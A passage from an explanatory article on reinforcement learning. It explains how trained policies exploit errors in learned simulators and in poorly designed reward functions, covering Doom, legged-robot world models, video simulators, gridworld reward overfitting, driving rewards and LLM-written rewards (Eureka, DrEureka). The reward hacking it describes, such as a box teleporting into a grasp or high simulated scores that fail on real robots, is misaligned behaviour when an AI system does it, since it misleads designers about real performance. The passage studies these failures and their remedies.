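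At higher temperatures, the learned simulator produced fireballs again. The added randomness also made exploits less reliable, as sensor noise and domain randomisation do in physics simulators, because moves that cancel a fireball under one random draw may fail under the next. At 1.30, however, the agent sometimes died no matter what it did. This makes the scores of good and bad controllers more alike, so the algorithm has less information for choosing between them. The controller trained at this temperature played more cautiously, and its scores had a standard deviation of 139 points across games, compared with 556 at 1.15.

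As the temperature rises in the table, the simulator scores fall steadily, while the real scores rise and then fall. The best temperature therefore can't be identified from the simulator scores. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing the controllers in the real game, which is easy with Doom but expensive with a robot.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

Each prediction in an imagined rollout becomes the input for the next one, so errors can build up. If an error grows by 5% per step, it is 1.3 times its original size after five steps and more than 130 times after a hundred. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, which runs many short rollouts, each starting from a recorded real state and ending after a few steps, before the policy can steer the model far from the data. But short rollouts leave out later rewards, so MBPO estimates those with another network,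 which makes errors of its own.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where there are plenty of recordings and disagree where there are few, because different predictions can fit the sparse data equally well. A policy trained across the whole ensemble benefits from an exploit only if the networks share the error it relies on.

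A program can also subtract the disagreement from the reward, as Tianhe Yu and colleagues did in 2020 with a method called MOPO. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, use it for walking robots. They train the policy on a penalised reward:

r̃(o, a) = r(o, a) − λ × u(o, a)

Here o is what the robot's sensors report, a is the action, and r is the ordinary reward. The disagreement u is the variance of five predictions of the next sensor readings, given the recent history. The number λ sets how much disagreement costs. Its effect is easiest to see with invented numbers for three ways a robot might behave:

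| Behaviour | Reward per step | Disagreement | Penalised reward, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an error in the model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Walking | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Standing still | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The exploit scores highest when λ is 0.5, walking when it is 1, and standing still when it is 2. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned simulator but collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2.0 or above, the robot often stood in place or barely moved. A value of 1.0 worked well. They acknowledge that λ may need adjusting for each task. Adjusting it calls for tests outside the learned simulator, as with the temperature in Doom.

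### The Robotic World Model

The learned simulator in these experiments extends one that the same researchers described earlier that year. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) set out to make long imagined rollouts accurate. For ANYmal D, their network takes the last 32 time steps as input and predicts 45 numbers, including the robot's speed, tilt and joint angles. It makes 50 of these predictions per simulated second.

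Teacher forcing, the usual way to train such a network, gives it the true state before every prediction. In a rollout, though, the network has to predict from its own earlier, slightly wrong output. Li and colleagues therefore had it predict eight steps in a row from its own output during training, and penalised the error at all eight. They then trained the walking policy on 4,096 imagined robots at a time, for 100 steps (two seconds) per update.

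Early in training, the policy exploited small errors in the learned model, so the reward predicted by the model was higher than the true reward. The two converged as training went on. The finished policy scored 0.90 for following speed commands, the same as a policy trained with a standard algorithm in a physics simulator. Policies for ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid were then run on the physical robots without retraining, and the robots walked and stayed upright after unexpected impacts.

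This is a success for long rollouts, but the network had learned from 6 million time steps of physics simulation. The experiment therefore shows that a network can copy a physics simulator well enough to train a walking policy. The copy can inherit any errors in the original. Li and colleagues say they didn't continue the training on a real robot because, when they simulated doing so, policies exploited errors in the model and caused an average of more than 20 failures, such as collisions.

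The later version with the disagreement penalty was meant to work without a physics simulator. Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking by a real ANYmal D, trained the model and the policy on recorded data, and ran the policy on the robot. In an appendix, they say the real recordings weren't enough for fully stable training, partly because they didn't show when the feet or knees touched the ground. They recommend adding simulated data, which include these contacts. The recordings also came from an expert policy that never fell or collided with anything.

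### An audit of the Robotic World Model

In November 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, published *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, a detailed check of the system. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code. Singh then trained new versions on Li and colleagues' released recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking.

The audit supports the main idea behind the training method. Networks trained by teacher forcing had about 10% less error one step ahead than networks trained on their own predictions, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368. Singh also found that a small error grew about 3.4-fold in two seconds in networks trained to predict only one step, but shrank to less than half in networks trained on eight of their own steps. However, the released network amplifies small errors and still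 predicts well.

The disagreement penalty did less well. Singh compared the released model's disagreement with its actual errors 100 steps ahead. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement were an accurate standard deviation.

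The disagreement among the five predictors was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps. A larger λ could make up for a constant error, but no single λ can correct both of these. One cause is that the predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much they can disagree. The program also averages their predictions at every step and gives all five the same average to continue from. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

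Singh built a model of ANYmal D by hand in the physics simulator MuJoCo to test policies. The released policy of Li and colleagues fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the model was realistic enough for a good policy to walk in. Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt learned simulators. Inside the learned simulators, these policies earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released simulator. In MuJoCo, all three fell in all 80 episodes, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10%.

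Inside the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of these policies' episodes ended in a fall. The recording contains no falls, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. The policies exploited this, and their states and commands ended up 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the released policy's.

These three simulators had no disagreement penalty, so they don't test the complete method. Singh also rebuilt the simulator with five predictors and the penalty. Of two policies trained this way, one stood still and the other fell in every episode.

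Singh ran into a different problem with more data, after training a new simulator on 6 million MuJoCo time steps, many with noisy or random movements. During policy training, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The penalty for disagreement was larger than the reward for walking, so every extra step lowered the return, and the policy learned to end the episode immediately. For example, if walking earns 0.5 per step and the penalty is 0.7, a robot that falls at once loses less than one that keeps going. Singh later found two mistakes in how these simulators were built, including too little training, so their failure doesn't show that more data is useless.

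### Better predictions and worse policies

The audit suggests that the learned simulator that predicts best may not be the best one to choose. When Singh trained a simulator on the 6 million time steps for twice as long, it predicted the MuJoCo robot more accurately than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the released policy, which walks well in MuJoCo, fell in 39% of the episodes inside Singh's simulator and in none inside the released one.

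To test this further, Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator, briefly continuing their training on new data from the MuJoCo robot. This should have made the copies better suited to that robot. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and scored how well they followed commands without falling. Standing still scored 0.069 and the released policy scored 0.942. A copy counted as a failure if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

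| Fine-tuning steps | Copies that failed, original learning rate | Copies that failed, one tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | not tested |
| 20 | 4 of 4 | not tested |
| 80 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 160 | not tested | 2 of 2 |
| 320 | not tested | 2 of 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released simulator did at both one step and eight steps, but 13 of them failed. At each horizon, the three copies with the lowest error were all among those 13.

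However, only two of the copies predicted better at 100 steps, the length of the rollouts that the policies trained on. Eight steps cover just 0.16 seconds of walking. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using short-range accuracy as a guide to policy quality, but it doesn't show that a simulator with better long-range predictions would produce worse policies. The correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is too wide to establish whether the relationship is positive or negative.

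Some of the failures may have a cause other than exploitation. Fine-tuning increased the disagreement between the five predictors in most of the copies while λ stayed the same, so the penalty for walking may have become too large. Singh suggests this explanation but hasn't tested it.

The audit also illustrates objective mismatch, a problem that Nathan Lambert and colleagues named in 2020. A learned simulator's accuracy on recorded movements is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new movements that a policy tries in training.

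The best check in the audit was to take a policy already known to walk and run it inside each simulator. Singh measured how well the policy followed commands and how much the five predictors disagreed. These measurements correlated at 0.79 and 0.84 with how well newly trained policies walked. But all the simulators in this comparison were versions of the released one, so the check may only show how much each version differed from the original. The check also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator won't have.

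The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground. It uses a hand-built physics model, and none of the policies ran on hardware. Singh worked mostly on a 2017 laptop, so the policies got only 500 training updates, and even the best ones fell often. The results don't contradict Li and colleagues' demonstrations of walking robots. They show that a small change can make a working simulator fail, and that the usual accuracy tests don't always detect it.

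### Policies that exploit video simulators

Robots that handle objects usually work from camera images, so their learned simulators have to generate video. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in such a simulator to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one exploit, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

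Amigo and colleagues used these exploits to improve the simulator. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot and retrained the simulator with the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. People also explored the simulator with virtual-reality headsets to find places where the video went wrong.

After the seven rounds, the policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained in the same simulator with the same reward, succeeded once. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained in the unpatched simulator, so it doesn't measure how much the patching helped. Exploits may also remain after patching, since *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies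 is large.

The humanoid's policy began with no knowledge of the task, so nothing kept it close to realistic movements. Many other robots start with a policy that is a vision-language-action model, a network already trained on demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Such a policy can still exploit a simulator. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model generating a successful grasp where the real robot failed. If a policy earns reward for such a video, training reinforces the failed grasp.

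Jiang and colleagues start some imagined rollouts just before the difficult part of a task, often from a situation where the current policy has failed. The simulator then predicts fewer frames before the moment that decides success, so its errors have less time to build up. This applies the idea of MBPO's short rollouts to the moments that matter most. The researchers also update the simulator once during training with recordings of the improved policy, because that policy makes movements that the original recordings didn't contain.

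The table compares this method's success rates with those of WMPO, an earlier method that uses a video model as a simulator without these safeguards. In the simulated tasks, the starting policy had learned from one demonstration of each task.

| Test | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated tasks | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Long simulated tasks | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
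| Real Franka Panda arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real AgileX Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO didn't help on the long tasks, where prediction errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR helped on these tasks, and its gains carried over to both real robot arms. But WoVR also uses a larger and more accurate video model than WMPO, so its advantage can't all be attributed to its safeguards.

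Other researchers have adapted the older remedies to video. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains an additional model to score how unrealistic each part of an imagined rollout is, and penalises the worst parts. This resembles the disagreement penalty, except that the score comes from the additional model instead of an ensemble. World-VLA-Loop, described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), adds the updated policy's rollouts to the simulator's training data.

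*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several comparison policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the learned simulator. It recommends testing on the real robot during training and stopping early, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from. Both measures limit how far a policy can exploit the simulator, but they also limit how much it can improve.

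Some video simulators already predict real success rates well. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two policies on each of three tasks, running each combination 120 times in the learned simulator and 120 times on the real robot. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97. With only six points, much of this correlation could come from some tasks being harder than others, both in the simulator and in reality. The comparison also preceded any reinforcement learning in the simulator, so neither policy could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

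## Reward functions tuned by trial and error

A reward function can overfit to the learning algorithm used to tune it, even if the simulator is perfect. A designer picks some numbers, trains a policy, watches what it does, then changes the numbers and trains again. If the algorithm stays the same throughout, the designer may settle on numbers that suit only that algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of the 24 practitioners asked had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error.

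### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Booth and colleagues studied this in Hungry Thirsty, a simulated grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. An agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and only drinking at the water ends its thirst. Under a good policy, the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back to the water.

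The task metric is the number of steps without hunger. It could serve as the reward, but an untrained agent would rarely earn anything, so designers like to add shaping rewards, such as one for quenching thirst. In this study, a reward function is four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent earns a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is only hungry, c when it is only thirsty, and d when it is neither. In this notation, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

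An algorithm, its settings and an environment together make up a learning context. A reward function is overfit to certain contexts if some rival does worse in those contexts but better across the wider range. In symbols, let M(r, D) be the average task metric of policies trained with reward function r in the set of contexts D. Then r₁ is overfit to D₁, a small part of D, if there is an r₂ for which

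M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

### Rankings that change with the learner

The researchers allowed nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers and discarded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. They counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, out of a possible 400,000, so a high score required fast learning as well as a good final policy.

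They ranked the reward functions by this score, then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves an estimate, and ranked them again. They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take longer to train, so this comparison covered only 107 reward functions, all written by people. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

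| Contexts compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that two reward functions picked at random rank in the same order in both contexts about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each score averages only ten agents, so even two rankings under identical settings would not match perfectly. To check that the largest differences were real, the researchers trained another 1,000 agents for each of the reward functions in the next table, which shows the agents' average number of steps without hunger at each discount factor.

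| Reward function | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 13,000 | 94,000 | not retested |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 81,000 | 88,000 | not retested |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 |

The first reward function gives the agent 0.1 at each step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 at every other step. Eating while not thirsty is the only way to avoid the penalty, so the intended policy is the best one at any discount factor. Yet the agents did about seven times better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99.

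A likely reason is that the agents with a discount factor of 0.99 had to learn larger values and ran out of training time. A penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 at a discount factor γ of 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they have to fall towards −5 or −100 before the extra 1.1 for a good step stands out. At a learning rate of 0.05, an estimate takes about 100 updates to get two thirds of the way there at 0.8, and about 2,000 at 0.99.

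Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. Under the reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], being only hungry is penalized slightly more than being both hungry and thirsty, so drinking lowers the agent's reward until it reaches the food. At a discount factor of 0.5, a thirsty agent that never drinks loses 0.1 in total. If it drinks and then walks five steps to the food, it loses about 0.15 on the way, and from that distance the food is worth less than 0.02. Even a perfect learner would therefore stay thirsty, because the reward function describes the wrong task at this discount factor, which is a different fault from slow learning.

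The third reward function originally ranked first, at 0.8, but clearly lost to the fourth in the retest. This was probably a case of the optimizer's curse.

The fourth reward function did well at all three discount factors, so the weak correlations don't mean that every reward function is fragile. This function is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the task metric itself. But staying close to the metric doesn't protect completely. At a learning rate of 0.25, the fourth reward function fell to about 54,000 steps, while the best one reached 77,000.

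### What 30 experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning work on the same task. Most were doctoral students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 29 of the 30 added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric.

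The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward function directly, so a weak learning algorithm couldn't affect the result. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task their designers had in mind.

Only 22 of the experts had tried several reward functions and made a final choice that worked at least in the easier layout. Of these, 15 (68%) overfit, meaning they had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with PPO, A2C or DDQN under standard settings. One expert had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes of DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 1,000.

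This test is lenient because losing with any one of the three algorithms counts as overfitting. When the researchers averaged over all three, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfit. The definition of overfitting requires that the final choice was better with the expert's own algorithm and settings. Neither test checks this, so some of these experts may have chosen badly rather than overfit.

The cause of the invalid reward functions is clearer. The experts spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them rated how good each situation was and turned the ratings into rewards. One reasoned that it was better not to be thirsty than not to be hungry, and set the rewards to [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a ranking that seems sensible for single moments can still produce an invalid reward function.

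Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way. It earns 2.7 walking to the food, about 10 eating for ten steps, and −9 walking back thirsty. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water and drinking earns at least 0.18 per step, even if the agent sometimes becomes thirsty there, so the best policy under this reward function is to drink forever.

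Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet also wrote the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which has this fault when food and water are far apart.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers can add intermediate rewards without this danger by penalizing lost progress as well as rewarding gains. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that such loops earn no net reward when the designer includes the penalty.

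In their method, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus

B(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so the bonuses change every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If episodes end, the potential has to be zero at the end for this to hold exactly.

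In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could set the potential to 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, the added reward is 0.99 when the agent quenches its thirst, −0.01 for each further step without thirst, and −1 when it becomes thirsty again. After discounting, these sum to zero over each cycle of drinking and becoming thirsty, so the agent gains nothing by staying at the water. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments.

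Even with potential-based shaping, a reward function can suit one learner and not another. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping bonuses learns exactly as it would without them if its initial estimates were higher by Φ(s). Low initial estimates can make the search for a goal extremely slow, while high ones encourage the agent to try everything. A potential that corrects one agent's poor initial estimates may therefore slow another agent whose estimates were already good.

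The guarantee also depends on the discount factor. If someone lowers γ to 0.8 but keeps the bonuses computed for 0.99, an agent that drinks and becomes thirsty ten steps later gains a net discounted bonus of about 0.85, because the later penalty is heavily discounted.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then adjust the second reward freely and still judge every algorithm by the first. Without this separation, comparisons favour whichever algorithm they used while tuning the reward.

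### Rewards for autonomous driving

The same habits appear in research on driving, a much more dangerous task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, mostly in simulation. At least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process to the researchers had used trial and error.

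For nine of the reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes the higher return.

The other two assigned the crash a lower return than parking, but could still rank reckless driving above it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −50. Driving then has a higher expected return than parking if fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine published reward functions and compared it with accident statistics. Even the strictest function would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for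 drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

One argument for such light penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, the algorithm may learn to leave the car parked and never improve. But a penalty that suits an untrained policy is too small for a competent one. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty in advance, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

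### Checking a reward without training a policy

The parked-car test needs no training, and Muslimani and colleagues turned the idea into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of one run. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and a program checks whether the reward function gives the better one a higher return. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, the coefficient is

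(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the driving example also includes a risky driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the rest, for an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks this driver above the parked car, but most people would rank the driver below it. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

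Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96) than without it (3.19). However, the "expert" ranking of trajectories came from the task metric, which a designer often doesn't have.

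*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that was closer to real design work. In it, 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated Moon lander to match a human expert's judgements. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the target 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. The groups were very small and results within each varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The task remained laborious, as participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

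The coefficient can detect a reward function that describes the wrong task, but not one that works well with only one learning algorithm. The 2025 paper proves that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, so two reward functions can have the same coefficient even though an algorithm learns quickly from one and slowly from the other. The coefficient also covers only the trajectories that someone has ranked, and a trained policy may find a high-reward trajectory that nobody thought to include.

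Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose avoiding trial and error. Designers would work out why each objective matters, choose measurable outcomes, and then set the weights by answering questions about invented trajectories. Even a reward function built this way would need testing with more than one learner.

### From a gridworld to larger systems

Hungry Thirsty is a single small task with a known metric, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks need study. The problem could be worse in large systems, which often have many more reward terms to tune and cost far more to retrain with a second algorithm. But the gridworld scores count every step of a short training run, so a reward function that only slows learning lowers them. It would look less harmful to a team that can train for longer.

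Some direct evidence comes from language models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a separate neural network, the reward model, scores the language model's answers. They proved that learning is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model. For example, if a reward model gives a high score to only one of two good answers, a language model that sometimes produces that answer will quickly learn to produce it more often, while one that almost never does will learn very little.

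Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that produced the most improvement differed between language models. They also took a reward model that ranked all answers correctly and shrank the differences between its scores. Training with it then produced slower improvement than training with less accurate reward models. The language models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards but far larger than a table for a 16-square grid.

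Evidence from automated reward design is less direct. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for systems in which a language model writes and revises reward functions, mostly for simulated robots. Only four clearly helped across the methods and tasks tested. This suggests that design choices that help with one combination of method and task often don't help with others, although many of the measured effects were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit.

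## Reward functions written by language models or found by search

The experts who worked on Hungry Thirsty tried about four reward functions each. A program can write, test and revise hundreds, and since 2023 researchers have used language models to do this for robots. The resulting reward functions often train better policies than human-written ones, at least by the score that guided the search. But that score usually comes from a single simulator, so a longer search is more likely to find a reward function that scores well because of the simulator's errors.

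### How Eureka writes and revises a reward function

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) described the loop that most later systems follow. Its inputs are a description of the task, the simulator's code with any existing reward function removed, and a task metric, F. For example, when two robot hands have to turn a cup around, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

1. The language model GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions as short programs.
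2. The learning algorithm PPO trains a policy on each one in simulation.
3. The system computes F for each policy and keeps the reward function with the highest score.
4. GPT-4 receives this reward function, along with F and the value of each reward term at intervals during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats for five rounds in total.

The feedback in step 4 helps GPT-4 find the part of the reward function that needs changing. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, the policy is not learning from it and GPT-4 can rewrite it. When the researchers fed back only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

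Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. They ran the whole search five times per task, generating up to 400 reward functions for each. Eureka's reward functions beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, even though the experiment used PPO settings chosen to suit the designers' reward functions. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which the researchers describe as a first.

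Most of the generated reward functions correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better policies, so the search was doing more than adjusting familiar designs.

### What the search can overfit to

Training twice on the same reward function produces two different policies, so a candidate reward function can get the highest score in a round through luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Eureka therefore trains five new policies on the final reward function and reports their average score.

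Retraining can't remove an error in the simulator, because all five new policies train under the same wrong physics. Suppose a simulated motor never overheats. A reward function that penalises high torque will tend to produce a slower policy and a lower F, so the search will drop the penalty, even though a real motor needs it to avoid overheating.

The reward function can also overfit to the learning algorithm. In step 4, GPT-4 receives feedback on how well PPO handled each term, so its revisions suit PPO. Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues as a reason for giving this feedback. The feedback is useful to a team that will keep using PPO. But Ma and colleagues also used PPO for their final comparisons, so those comparisons don't show whether the reward functions would work with a different algorithm.

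Finally, F may leave out something that people care about. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward function. They showed 20 people videos of the policy trained with the revised reward function and the policy trained with Eureka's best reward function. A large majority preferred the policy based on human comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait.

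Some later systems search more thoroughly. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the reward functions in a tree, where each revision branches off from the version it changed. The program usually revises high-scoring versions, but it gives a bonus to rarely explored branches, so it can return to an idea that Eureka would have discarded. RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods across 17 simulated tasks. However, a better search for high values of F doesn't correct errors in F.

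### Taking generated rewards to a real robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the loop to physical robots in *DrEureka*. They point out that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, which biases the search towards reward functions without safety terms. An engineer could add these terms afterwards, but too large a penalty can make the robot overcautious.

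DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the task description. For the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, it asked for a steady body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits, as well as a speed of 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote a reward function that multiplies five terms, for speed, body height, upright posture, joint limits and smoothness. A robot that runs at the right speed with its body 10 cm too low keeps only about 61% of the reward, and one that moves a joint past its limit gets nothing. If the terms were added, extra speed could make up for a jerky gait.

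The safety instruction changes the reward functions GPT-4 writes, but the search still ranks them by how closely the robot keeps to the target speed. Safe behavior therefore depends on GPT-4 including suitable safety terms.

DrEureka then chooses ranges for domain randomisation. It takes the policy trained on the best reward function and changes one physical parameter at a time, leaving the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become that parameter's limits. GPT-4 uses these limits to choose which parameters to randomise and over what ranges. Testing the policy this way reduced the largest allowed shift in the Go1's centre of mass a hundredfold. It did not narrow the friction range, because the policy succeeded at both extremes tested, 0 and 10. In one configuration, GPT-4 narrowed that range to 0.5–5 on its own.

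The test takes little compute because it requires no further training, but it has two weaknesses. A policy may cope with weak motors or a heavy load alone but fall when it has both. The limits also describe what the policy can tolerate in simulation, which may differ from the conditions the real robot will meet.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 16 sets of ranges, trained policies on each set, and ran all the policies on a real Go1 on a 5-metre track. The table compares the results with those from other ways of choosing the reward function and the ranges.

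| Reward function | Randomisation ranges | Average speed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Eureka | None | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 m/s | 4.83 m |
| DrEureka | Full limits from the test | 1.43 m/s | 4.33 m |
| DrEureka | Random, within the limits | 0.98 m/s | 2.81 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the limits | 0.09 m/s | 0.31 m |
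| DrEureka | GPT-4, within the limits (average of 16) | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, within the limits (best of 16) | 1.83 m/s | 5.00 m |

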